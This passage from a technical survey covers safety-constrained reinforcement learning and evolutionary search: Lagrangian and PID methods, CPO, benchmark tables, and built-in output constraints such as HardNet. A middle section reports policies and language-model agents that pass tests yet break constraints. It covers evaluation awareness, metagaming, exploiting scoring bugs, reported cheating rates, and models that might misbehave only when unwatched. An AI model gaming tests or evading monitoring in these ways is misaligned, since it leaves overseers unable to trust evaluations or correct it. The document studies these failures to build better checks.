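Engineers know the plain update as integral control, because λ adds up all past deviations from the limit. Stooke and colleagues replaced it with a PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative), a standard device in industrial control:

λ = max(0, K_P · Δ + K_I · I + K_D · ∂)

Δ is the current excess over the budget, I is the running sum of past excesses (never below zero), and ∂ is the rise in cost since the last round, or zero if the cost fell. The proportional term responds to a violation immediately and fades with it. The derivative term responds to a rising cost even before the cost reaches the budget.

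The modified update in the table adds a proportional term with K_P = 0.1. The cost peaks at 37.5 instead of 47.4, drops below the budget in round 12 and settles near it. Also adding a derivative term with K_D = 0.1 makes λ positive by round 3, when the cost is still 20, and lowers the peak to 34.7. The policy still exceeds the budget for several rounds.

In Stooke and colleagues' experiments, proportional control removed most of the oscillation over a wide range of settings while keeping the reward high. On one task with a four-legged robot with twelve joints, adding the derivative term also removed the overshoot. A much larger K_I stopped the oscillations too, but it made the penalty swing between extremes and lowered the reward. The settings depend on the scale of the reward, because multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing the controller's settings by ten, unless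 the algorithm rescales the two gradients to match.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

The Lagrangian method corrects a policy after it has violated the constraint. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) tries to keep every new policy within the constraint by predicting whether it will comply before running it. Achiam and colleagues presented CPO as the first general-purpose policy search algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning that guarantees the policy will nearly satisfy the constraint at each iteration.

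The guarantee comes from a bound on how much the cost can differ between an old policy π and a new policy π′:

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) ≤ 1/(1 − γ) · E[A_C(s, a) + 2γε/(1 − γ) · D(s)]

The average is over states s that the old policy visits and actions a that the new one would take there. A_C(s, a) is the cost advantage, meaning how much more cost than usual the old policy would incur after taking action a in state s. The algorithm can estimate this term from episodes it already has. The other term accounts for the new policy visiting different states. D(s) measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ in state s, and ε is the largest absolute value of the new policy's average cost advantage in any state.

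An update that kept the whole right-hand side within budget would satisfy the constraint every time, provided that the first policy did. But when γ is close to 1, the last term is so large that the policy could hardly change from one round to the next. CPO therefore drops it and limits the size of the step instead. In each round it picks the policy with the highest expected reward advantage that meets two conditions:

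1. J_C(π) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d, so the predicted cost is within budget.
2. The average KL divergence between the new and old policies, another measure of how far their action probabilities differ, is at most δ.

The second condition defines a trust region, the neighbourhood of the old policy in which the prediction should be good. It leaves a weaker guarantee:

J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε/(1 − γ)²

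With the illustrative values γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the last term is about 140. If the cost per step is at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the bound rules out nothing.

Even this bound assumes that each step is solved exactly, which is impractical for a neural network. CPO instead approximates the reward and cost as linear and the divergence as quadratic, and it estimates all three from a limited number of episodes. It then shortens the step until the estimates satisfy the constraints, but if those episodes happened to contain few violations, the estimated cost will be too low. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that CPO may take a bad step that puts the policy over the cost limit. If no step within the trust region can then satisfy the constraint, CPO takes a recovery step that lowers the cost without regard to reward.

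"Constrained Policy Optimization" (CPO) also recommends adding a safety margin to the cost. In most of the paper's experiments, this margin was a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon, and it almost completely made up for the approximation errors. CPO kept the cost close to the limit on all the paper's tasks, while a Lagrangian baseline often over- or undercorrected. But Stooke and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison in Safety Gym in which simple Lagrangian algorithms did as well as CPO or better.

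### Eight algorithms on six speed-limited robots

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended Safety Gym and tested eight constrained algorithms on it. In six of the tasks, a simulated robot earns more reward by moving faster but has to stay below a speed limit. According to *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025), the cost is 1 for each step above the limit and 0 otherwise, and the limit is half the speed that an unconstrained policy reached after a million training steps.

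Curcio and colleagues reprint the results to compare them with their own method's. Each figure is the average cost per episode, which under this definition is the number of steps above the speed limit.

| Algorithm | Humanoid | Ant | Walker2d | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 18.95 | 5.43 | 4.90 | 22.30 | 0 | 27.68 |
| TRPO-Lag | 59.85 | 3.63 | 19.18 | 17.67 | 25.23 | 20.98 |
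| RCPO | 20.57 | 14.12 | 3.72 | 14.85 | 13.95 | 22.56 |
| CPPO-PID | 0 | 10.23 | 8.90 | 11.11 | 1.09 | 22.92 |
| CPO | 0.22 | 14.10 | 20.15 | 12.12 | 5.68 | 20.46 |
| PCPO | 0.18 | 10.18 | 17.73 | 12.79 | 15.64 | 17.31 |
| CUP | 19.88 | 23.56 | 4.39 | 5.37 | 4.28 | 23.93 |
| FOCOPS | 23.23 | 15.07 | 3.93 | 7.43 | 2.88 | 32.62 |

PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag and RCPO are Lagrangian methods, and CPPO-PID is the PID version. PCPO, CUP and FOCOPS are later methods related to CPO. PCPO improves the reward, then projects the policy back into the permitted set. FOCOPS solves the constrained trust-region problem directly, then projects the solution back onto the policies the network can represent.

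Only 2 of the 48 entries are zero, but the algorithms were meant to keep cost within a limit, not eliminate it. Ji and colleagues give a cost limit of 25 for their comparison with other implementations. They report their main results as multiples of the limit, and multiplying these by 25 gives almost exactly the figures above, so the limit was 25 here too. Of the 48 entries, 44 are within it. Ji and colleagues write that all the algorithms kept within the limit on the speed tasks, but four entries in their results exceed it, including TRPO-Lag on the humanoid at more than twice the limit.

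The algorithms changed behaviour a great deal. On the Ant task, unconstrained PPO (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) had a cost of about 958 per episode, compared with 5.43 for its Lagrangian version, PPO-Lag. Ji and colleagues report that PPO-Lag reduced cost on the speed tasks by an average of 98%, with 45% less reward.

The two zeros are weak evidence that those policies never speed. Curcio and colleagues describe the figures as averages over 10 evaluation rounds with several random seeds. A sample that small can easily miss occasional violations, like those of policy B in the previous section.

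The algorithms did worse where the environment was more random. Ji and colleagues also ran all eight algorithms on 20 navigation tasks with obstacles and hazardous areas, and 87 of the 160 results were over the limit (counted here from their table). All eight exceeded the limit on one task, in which a model racing car has to press buttons.

The meaning of a budget also depends on how the task measures cost. *SB-TRPO* (2025), which aims at hard constraints, notes that cost scales differ between Safety Gymnasium tasks. *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark, assigns a fixed cost for leaving the permitted region, but the cost of entering a hazard area can grow with how far the robot goes in. A budget of 25 units might then allow one deep intrusion or many shallow ones. *CRAX* also treats the safety limit as a budget that users can tighten or relax to change the difficulty.

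### Violations during training

All of these algorithms can violate the constraint in training even if the finished policy doesn't, partly because they explore by adding randomness to their actions. This has much the same effect as mutation. If a policy turns the cart round just before the end of the track, the added randomness can make the cart run off in some training episodes, although it never would otherwise.

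Another reason is that a learner without a model of the environment finds out which actions are unsafe by taking them. Training often starts with λ at zero, as in the experiments of Achiam and colleagues and Stooke and colleagues, so the policy is at first optimized for reward alone. CPO also violates the constraint early in training if its initial policy already exceeds the safety limit.

An average over training episodes can hide how bad some of them are. *Saute RL* (2022) reports the spread for a task in which a simulated car drives to a series of goals:

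| Algorithm | Mean cost | Cost exceeded in 10% of episodes | Cost exceeded in 1% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| PID Lagrangian | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| Sauté | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

The PID method had a lower mean cost than the unconstrained algorithm but a higher cost in its worst 1% of episodes. Sauté adds the remaining budget to the policy's observations, much as Castellano and colleagues do, and it earned nearly the same reward as the others. It is described as almost surely safe, but its mean cost in training was not zero. Since at most 1% of episodes had any cost, those that did must have averaged at least 22.

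### Combining evolution with constrained reinforcement learning

In evolutionary reinforcement learning, a separate learner trains on the experience of a whole population of policies. From time to time, a copy of the learner replaces the worst member of the population. *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Hu, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tries to add a constraint to this design. It uses five simulated robots, each with a limit of 0.4 on its average motor torque per episode.

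Hu and colleagues first put the constraint only in the learner, as a penalty on its reward, while the evolutionary part still ranked policies by reward alone. With large penalties, violations on the HalfCheetah task fell quickly at first, but they rose again between 100,000 and 500,000 time steps as the reward increased. Hu and colleagues explain that selection kept favouring policies that ignored the limit, and these policies supplied most of the learner's training experience. Selection also tended to discard copies of the learner.

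Their remedy, ECRL, puts the constraint in both parts. It orders the population by stochastic ranking, which sometimes compares policies by reward and sometimes by violation. It also gives each policy its own multiplier and keeps a record of recent costs to make the multiplier updates steadier. On Hopper and Swimmer, ECRL was the only method tested that met the limit. On Ant all the methods met it, and on HalfCheetah and Walker2d none did, although ECRL came closest. Versions with only the ranking or only the multipliers did worse on most tasks. The limit again applies to an average, so even on Hopper and Swimmer the robot's torque could exceed 0.4 at any moment.

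### Claims of zero violations

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) combined an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm with a filter that replaces unsafe actions, and tested it on two Safety Gymnasium tasks, Goal and Circle. With a filter that simulated what would follow from an action, there were no violations, even during training, and the reward matched or exceeded that of CPO and the unconstrained algorithm. With a filter that relied on a learned estimate of safety instead, violations fell sharply but not to zero. Eliminating violations therefore depended on the filter being correct, a condition discussed in the section on blocking unsafe actions.

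Curcio and colleagues also report that policies that passed a statistical test after training had zero violations on the six speed-limited tasks. Both claims depend on a check outside the reinforcement learning objective.

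## How policies pass the evaluation and still break the constraint

Even a check outside the objective relies on tests, and a policy can pass every test and still break the constraint in use. Sometimes it passes by luck, as when policy B gets through 20 episodes without running off the track. In other cases, the policy has a trait that makes it behave better in tests than in use, and selection can favour that trait. The cases below assume that the evaluator is fixed, so the search can change only the policy.

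### Organisms that stopped replicating when tested

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) describes how Charles Ofria of Michigan State University ran into this problem with Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for limited resources. These programs, called digital organisms, have no fitness score, but those that replicate faster leave more descendants. When an organism performs certain tasks, the system runs its code faster, which speeds up its replication.

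Ofria wanted to know how organisms evolve to withstand a high mutation rate. Faster replication would have obscured the answer, so he imposed a constraint that no mutant may replicate faster than its parent. He enforced it in three steps:

1. The system paused whenever a mutation occurred.
2. It ran the mutant in an isolated test environment and measured how fast it replicated.
3. It deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent, and otherwise left it in the population.

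Replication rates stayed constant at first, as Ofria expected, but later began to rise. He eventually found that the test environment gave the organisms the same inputs every time, and that some had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. They passed the test because they appeared not to replicate, but in the normal environment they replicated faster than their ancestors.

This required no foresight. A mutation that halts replication on a particular set of inputs barely reduces fitness where those inputs are rare. Once a lineage has the mutation, the test no longer removes its faster mutants.

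Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs in the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. The organisms now randomized whether they performed the tasks that sped up their replication. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and the survivors went on to replicate faster.

The fix that finally worked was to track replication rates along each lineage and eliminate, in real time, any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors. An organism could no longer escape elimination by replicating slowly during a single test at birth and speeding up afterwards.

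Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and give no measurements for this one. The anecdote is good evidence that a limit enforced by a selection rule can fail this way, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

The organisms in the experiment also benefited from evasion because the test measured only the violation, while they gained their advantage outside it. Many policy searches measure reward and violation in the same episodes, so a policy that held back in tests would also lose reward. A designer can recreate Ofria's problem by running a separate safety test and taking the reward from other episodes, or by retraining a deployed policy on the reward it earns in use.

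### How many tests make chance evasion unprofitable?

A simple model shows when it pays to break a constraint at random. (The model and its numbers are an illustration.) Suppose that each organism faces k independent tests per generation. In each test it shows the forbidden fast behaviour with probability p, and the system deletes it if it does. The survivors show the behaviour equally often in use, where it multiplies their growth by 1 + gp on average. The lineage then grows in each generation by a factor of

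(1 − p)^k · (1 + gp)

A lineage that never shows the behaviour has a factor of 1. For small p, the formula is close to 1 + (g − k)p, so occasional violations raise the factor above 1 only if g exceeds k. If g is at most k, a larger p doesn't help either, because the formula is at most e^((g−k)p), which is then no greater than 1.

The table gives the growth factor for g = 2, meaning an organism that always showed the behaviour would triple its growth.

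| Probability p of the fast behaviour | Growth with one test (k = 1) | Growth with three tests (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.10 | 1.080 | 0.875 |
| 0.25 | 1.125 | 0.633 |
| 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.250 |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.039 |

With one test, a lineage grows fastest if it shows the behaviour with probability 0.25. It then grows by 12.5% per generation, so after 20 generations it outnumbers a compliant lineage that started at the same size by ten to one. With three tests, every lineage that shows the behaviour shrinks.

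The number of tests must be at least g, which a designer rarely knows. If g is 5, three tests are too few, and a lineage with p = 0.1 grows by about 9% per generation. Selection against rare violations is also slow. With three tests and g = 2, a lineage that shows the behaviour once in a thousand trials shrinks by only 0.1% per generation and takes about 690 generations to halve, during which mutation can produce new lineages like it.

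Extra tests do not catch organisms that recognise the test. If the fast behaviour never occurs in tests but occurs with probability p in use, the growth factor is 1 + gp regardless of the number of tests, k.

### Four leaks and their signs

A leak occurs when a policy passes the enforcement step but still breaks the constraint. With a fixed evaluator, there can be four kinds of leak, and each needs a different repair.

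| Leak | Why the policy passes | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the test | It responds to a cue that occurs only in tests. | Violations appear when testers change the cue and leave the rest of the scenario alone. |
| Overfitting to the test scenarios | It is safe only in situations like those in the tests. | It passes the old scenarios and fails new ones. |
| Exploiting errors in the simulator or scoring code | The evaluator miscalculates the violation or the reward. | The score is implausibly good, and it collapses in a second simulator. |
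| Losing safe behaviour that no test exercises | Nothing in the evaluation depends on the lost behaviour. | An early candidate passes an extra test that its descendants fail, although their scores are no lower. |

If a cart's simulated position sensor always reads exactly zero at the start, while the real one is off by a few millimetres either way, a policy could use that difference to brake early only in tests. Adding the same amount of noise to the simulated reading would expose such a policy. New track scenarios would not expose it if they all started with a reading of exactly zero.

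A policy can overfit without such a cue if the scenarios contain a regularity. In one experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks to learn which objects were food and which were poison. They randomly changed which objects were edible in every generation, so that the networks could not evolve with the answer built in. But food and poison always alternated, and the best networks decided whether to eat by reversing their last result. These networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what their sensors detected. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

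*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a similar shortcut in reinforcement learning. An agent earned a reward for collecting a coin that always lay at the right end of a game level, and it learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

Testing on real equipment doesn't prevent overfitting. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one, and after 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. According to Lehman and colleagues, the circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperatures and exploited peculiarities of that chip.

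Errors in the evaluator are especially dangerous for a hard constraint, because they can turn a severe violation into a perfect score. In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The score penalised mechanical stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, which made him suspicious. The evolved software applied a force too large for the simulator to store, so the value overflowed to zero and the simulator recorded no stress. A larger penalty would not have helped, because it would have been multiplied by that zero.

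Even when the simulation is correct, a scoring rule can let a policy pass while breaking the constraint. GenProg, a program that repairs other software by evolving changes to it, once ran under a limit on processor time meant to prevent runaway computation. It produced programs that slept forever, which passed the evaluator's check because they used no processor time.

Correcting one error may only reveal another. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and their algorithm placed all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists changed their model to prevent this. The next search found another arrangement with an excellent score, but it broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

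The fourth leak can occur without any reward for unsafe behaviour. Suppose the first cart policies can brake safely on a wet track, but none of the tests includes one. In each generation, mutation destroys this ability in 0.5% of the offspring that still have it. After 200 generations, 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%, of lineages keep it. If the evaluator tested wet braking every ten generations and discarded the policies that failed, at most about 5% would lack it at any time. (These numbers are an illustration.)

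That calculation assumes that losing the ability does not affect the score. If early braking takes extra time, selection speeds up the loss. Suppose policies without the ability leave 5% more offspring. After 100 generations, only about 5% of the population would still brake safely on a wet track, compared with 61% if the loss did not affect the score. A runtime filter used during the search can also hide the loss by braking for the policy, as the section on blocking unsafe actions explains.

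Gradient training of a neural network carries a related risk, catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task destroys what the network learned before. Ellefsen and colleagues found the food-and-poison shortcut while studying this problem.

### Language-model agents that reason about the test

Unlike the evolved organisms and circuits, which had no concept of a test, language-model agents can describe one in words. These agents are policies that read text and act by writing replies, commands or code. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, and many of the models write out their intermediate reasoning in a chain of thought that researchers can read.

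In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it seemed to be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This awareness affected how often the model misbehaved.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, traced such remarks to a stage of reinforcement learning that came before any safety training and aimed only to make the model more capable. During this stage, the share of alignment-test samples in which the model said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, so the model had not started to call everything an alignment test. OpenAI also saw reasoning about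 grading and oversight increase in more recent training runs.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the term metagaming for any reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight that falls outside the task's scenario. Metagaming increased in both alignment and capability tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, since metagaming also rose in a test where reasoning length stayed about the same. In another test, the model was told how its score would affect its release. Its awareness of the evaluation rose significantly when a high score would block the release, but not when a low score would.

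*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a model that, over the course of capability training, came to give more weight to hints about what would earn reward than to direct instructions.

More metagaming did not lead to better behaviour in the tests. In many of the alignment tests, the rate of misbehaviour stayed high or increased, so the evidence doesn't show that training taught o3 to pass safety tests and misbehave elsewhere. But a policy can become better at recognising tests without being rewarded for it.

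Later safety training made the evidence harder to interpret. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples at the end of capability training to 2.7% in the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to act well for the right reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing down its reasoning about metagaming. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still working on a way to tell which had happened.

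If a model doesn't mention that it is being tested, that is weak evidence that it hasn't recognised the test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) measured the internal activity of six open-weight models along one direction, derived from 16 pairs of prompts that mentioned either a real user or an evaluator. They then checked whether this measure could separate ordinary user conversations from questions in a test of honesty. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that it correctly ranks a randomly chosen conversation against a randomly chosen test question, where 0.5 is chance. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 for every model.

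The models rarely mention this distinction between benchmark questions and chats. Another language model judged their responses, including any written reasoning, and found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses. The internal measure was also only weakly correlated (below 0.19) with whether a prompt led a model to mention evaluation. An AUROC of 0.7 leaves many errors, and a model that represents the distinction need not act on it. But when Heidari and colleagues artificially pushed the internal activity of several models towards the evaluation side, the models mentioned evaluation more often.

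### When the score depends on what counts as cheating

Agents can also exploit the scoring code, as GenProg did. In June 2026, METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any public model it had evaluated with the same standard agent software. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows.

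The time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts.

| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain the huge interval. Under the standard method, a cheating attempt that the detector misses still counts as a success.

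Cheating rates also vary between models and with the wording of the task. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, measures them with its CheatBench benchmark. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives rates from 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for xAI's Grok. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on the benchmark, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit cheating. METR also believes that prompts and task instructions can affect the rate it observes. A low rate under one set of instructions may therefore not hold under another.

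### Checks that can reveal a leak

The simplest check against overfitting is to draw new starting states and disturbances in every generation, so a policy cannot survive by fitting a fixed list of scenarios. Lehman suggests generating varied tests with quality-diversity algorithms, which are evolutionary searches for many different solutions instead of a single best one. These searches could find rare failures that ordinary sampling misses.

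New scenarios still share the simulator's errors, and they vary only what the designer thought to vary. Ellefsen and colleagues randomised which objects were edible but overlooked the order in which they appeared. A few new scenarios also can't rule out rare violations. The section on certifying neural policies describes published policies that failed when researchers ran many random tests on them.

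A test that looks the same as real use gives a policy no cues that it is being tested. OpenAI approximates such tests for its chat models by taking past conversations with real users, removing the last reply and having the new model write another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports almost no written metagaming in these simulations, and significantly more in some other tests, particularly those with impossible coding tasks.

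OpenAI measured the method's accuracy by simulating an older model, GPT-5.5, and comparing the results with its behaviour in real use. For types of misaligned behaviour, the simulated and real rates differed by a median factor of 1.5. Coding agents are harder to simulate because their commands change files and other systems. When OpenAI showed a model a real and a simulated record and asked which was real, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

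An error factor of 1.5 may be acceptable for comparing two models, but checking a hard constraint requires evidence about violations that may not occur even once in the sample. Past conversations also don't include new kinds of use. Even a test that perfectly imitates normal conditions can be evaded by chance, as Ofria found when his test inputs matched the normal ones.

Monitoring a policy in use checks it where the constraint applies. When OpenAI tried GPT-5.6 Sol internally, monitoring found that it took serious misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5. The increase was similar to what the simulations had predicted, although the absolute rates remained low. For the cart, a monitor could record how close the cart comes to the end of the track on each trip. If near misses are more common in use than in tests, engineers can withdraw the policy before the cart crashes.

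Ofria could safely detect violations as they happened, because deleting a digital organism harmed nothing. With a physical cart, the first violation may be the accident the constraint was meant to prevent. A policy may also behave well only where it expects monitoring. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that such a model could misbehave when it believes, rightly or wrongly, that nobody is watching.

A held-out evaluator is a separate set of tests whose results never influence which candidates survive, so selection cannot favour policies that exploit those particular tests. Ideally it has its own scenarios, simulator and scoring code, so that it doesn't repeat the first evaluator's errors. A second simulator that stored large numbers correctly would have exposed Feldt's braking software at once.

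That protection weakens each time designers act on the results. Suppose an unsafe policy has a 10% chance of passing the held-out tests, and the designers rerun the search after every failure. If every search produces an unsafe policy, the chance that one of the first ten passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The designers have then become part of the selection rule, and they need new held-out tests after each failure. (These numbers are an illustration.)

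The same thing can happen with monitoring. Developers turn misbehaviour they catch in use into new tests and then improve the model against them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that this may select for models that misbehave only where monitoring misses it. They also warn that training directly against a model's chain of thought may teach it to avoid detection. METR therefore considers it a good sign that OpenAI refrained from such training and that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were fairly overt. METR could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, because those models might have learned to evade detection. It adds that a traditional pre-release evaluation can't rule this out, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

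## Building the constraint into the policy's form and the mutation operators

The leaks in the previous section all depended on an evaluator missing a violation. Designers can rely less on the evaluator by making candidates that violate a safety constraint impossible to express. For that constraint, it then no longer matters whether a policy was lucky in its tests or could recognise them.

Surry and Radcliffe describe four ways to confine an evolutionary search to feasible candidates: rejection (covered in the section on fitness and selection), decoders, repair, and mutation and crossover operators that never produce infeasible offspring. Crossover combines parts of two parents. In all of these, the genome that the search changes is distinct from the policy that the genome produces. Yu and Bentley call the finished product the phenotype, and they aim for evolution to produce only legal phenotypes.

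### Bounded outputs and grammars

The simplest built-in constraint is a bound on the network's output. The cart's motor accepts commands between −2 and 2. If the last step of the network computes u = 2 · tanh(z), where z is the number the earlier layers produce, the command stays in that range for any weights. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) lists other standard components that work this way. A sigmoid function also sets upper and lower bounds, and a ReLU replaces negative outputs with zero. A softmax layer produces shares that add up to 1, so it could divide a fixed power budget among several motors.

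A grammar can also build the constraint into policies written as program code. In grammatical evolution, the genome is a string of numbers, and each number selects one of the grammar's rules until the program is complete. Mutation changes only the numbers, so every offspring is still a program that the grammar allows. For example, the grammar could start every cart program with the fixed rule "if the cart is moving outwards and has only its braking distance left, brake fully" and let the genome determine only what follows "else", so that no mutation could delete the braking rule.

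Gaps in the rule undermine the guarantee, and a search can find them. This rule doesn't apply when the cart is standing still, so a policy could stop 10 centimetres from the end, accelerate outwards for one time step, brake to a standstill in the next, and repeat. At this low speed the braking distance is under half a millimetre, so the rule takes over too late. Under the equations in the first section, without disturbances, the cart moves outwards by 0.8 millimetres with each repetition and leaves the track after about five seconds. To prevent this, the rule must also forbid outward acceleration from a standstill near the end.

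*A methodology for processing problem constraints in genetic programming* (Janikow, 1996) lets users state their own constraints on programs. The method converts these into a standard set, checks that the set can be satisfied, and then searches only the programs it permits. The experiments used constraints on a Boolean logic problem to avoid redundant search, not to make a policy safe.

### Decoders, repair and closed operators

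Suppose a cart policy has just two parameters, its cruising speed v and the distance s from the centre at which it starts to brake. Ignoring gusts and the delay of one time step, it stays on the track if

s + v²/4 ≤ 2

Parent A cruises at 2 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre. Parent B cruises at 1 metre per second and brakes at 1.75 metres. Both stop exactly at the end of the track. A crossover that takes the speed from A and the braking point from B produces an offspring that needs 1 metre to stop and has 25 centimetres left. (This example and its numbers are an illustration.)

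A decoder prevents this by changing what the genome stores. Here the genome could store v and a fraction q between 0 and 1, and the decoder would compute s = q · (2 − v²/4). Any genome with a speed of up to about 2.8 metres per second would then give a feasible policy. Both parents have q = 1, so the same crossover now produces an offspring that cruises at 2 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre. Surry and Radcliffe warn that decoders are often extremely difficult to design, because they must never produce an infeasible solution from any genome. It is also hard to ensure that a decoder can still produce the best solutions. A decoder that always set s to 1 metre and capped v at 2 metres per second would be safe, but it could never produce parent B.

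Repair lets the infeasible offspring appear, then changes it into a nearby feasible one. The cart's offspring could brake at 1 metre instead of 1.75, or slow down to 1 metre per second. The designer has to decide whether to write the repaired values back into the genome. According to Surry and Radcliffe, writing them back generally speeds up local improvement but can make it harder for the search to cross infeasible regions. They cite anecdotal evidence from Davis and Orvosh that writing back about 5% of the time works well. If the genome keeps its infeasible values, the repair step has to be part of the deployed policy, because the genome alone is unsafe.

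Closed operators turn feasible parents directly into feasible offspring. If crossover averages the parents' parameters instead of swapping them, the offspring cruises at 1.5 metres per second, brakes at 1.375 metres, and stops about 6 centimetres before the end. Averaging works here because the feasible set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two feasible points stays inside it. It would fail for a robot that can pass an obstacle on the left or right, since the average of the two routes runs into the obstacle. A closed mutation for the cart could change v and then draw s at random between 0 and 2 − v²/4. If the first generation is feasible and every operator is closed, all later generations are feasible too.

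These three methods need a usable description of the feasible set in terms of the parameters. The two-parameter cart has one, but there is seldom a formula linking a network's thousands of weights to where the cart stops. HardNet and POLICEd RL therefore constrain the network's outputs instead of its weights.

### HardNet

HardNet adds a final layer that corrects any output outside the limit. Let y be the action that the network proposes and u the action that the layer passes on. For a single linear limit aᵀu ≤ b, the layer computes

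u = y − a · max(0, aᵀy − b) / ‖a‖²

Both a and b may depend on the policy's observation. If y satisfies the limit, the max is zero and the action passes through unchanged. Otherwise the layer subtracts just enough to bring aᵀu down to b.

Suppose the cart has two motors that share a battery, and their combined acceleration must not exceed 2. Then a = (1, 1), b = 2 and ‖a‖² = 2. If the network outputs (1.8, 1.0), the sum of 2.8 is 0.8 too high, so the layer subtracts 0.8/2 = 0.4 from each value and passes on (1.4, 0.6). A mutation then changes the weights, and the network outputs (3.0, −0.4) for the same observation. The sum is now 0.6 too high, so the layer subtracts 0.3 from each value and passes on (2.7, −0.7), which again adds up to 2.

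The correction works for any y, whatever weights produced it. The limit therefore holds for the random network at the start of the search and after every mutation, crossover and learning update, as long as the search can change only the weights and not a, b or the projection itself. The exception is a mutation that makes the weights so large that y overflows. The formula then no longer returns an ordinary number, so the software needs a safe default action.

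In the second result, one motor gets a command of 2.7, which may be more than it can deliver. Min and Azizan extend the formula to several limits of the form b_l ≤ Au ≤ b_u, where each row of A describes one limit:

u = y + A⁺ · [max(0, b_l − Ay) − max(0, Ay − b_u)], with A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹

Since AA⁺ is the identity matrix, multiplying both sides by A shows that the layer clips each row of Ay to its own range. The proof assumes that some action satisfies all the limits at once and that the rows of A are linearly independent, so there can be no more rows than outputs. The two-motor cart has only two outputs but would need three rows, one for each motor and one for the battery. In such cases, Min and Azizan suggest using an optimisation solver to find the nearest permitted action for each observation, which takes more computation.

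They also prove that networks with the layer can approximate any permitted function as closely as desired, provided that the plain networks can. The proof assumes that A varies continuously with the observation and that the observations come from a closed and bounded set. It doesn't guarantee that a search will find the right weights. With a single output, every proposal beyond the limit leads to the same action, so a mutation that changes only how far a proposal overshoots has no effect on the score.

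In one test, Min and Azizan trained networks on 50 points from the middle of a function's range and then tested them on a wider range. The largest constraint violation was 3.16 for a plain network, 3.70 for one trained with a penalty and zero for HardNet. A penalty acts only where there are training data, whereas HardNet's projection applies everywhere.

### From action limits to state limits

A limit on actions can also keep the state safe if the designer knows how actions move the system. For this, Min and Azizan use a control barrier function, h, chosen so that every state with h ≥ 0 is safe. The policy must satisfy

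dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The closer the system gets to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach. If the dynamics are linear in the action, this condition is a linear limit on the action, and HardNet can enforce it.

For the cart moving towards the right-hand end, h could be the track left over after full braking, 2 − p − v²/4. As an illustration, at p = 1.5 and v = 1, h is 0.25. With α = 2 and no disturbance, the condition becomes −1 − u/2 ≥ −0.5, or u ≤ −1. If the network proposes accelerating at 1.5, the layer brakes at 1 instead. Using only the distance to the end, h = 2 − p, would not work because its rate of change, −v, doesn't contain u, so a is zero and the projection would divide by zero. This is the relative-degree problem from the first section.

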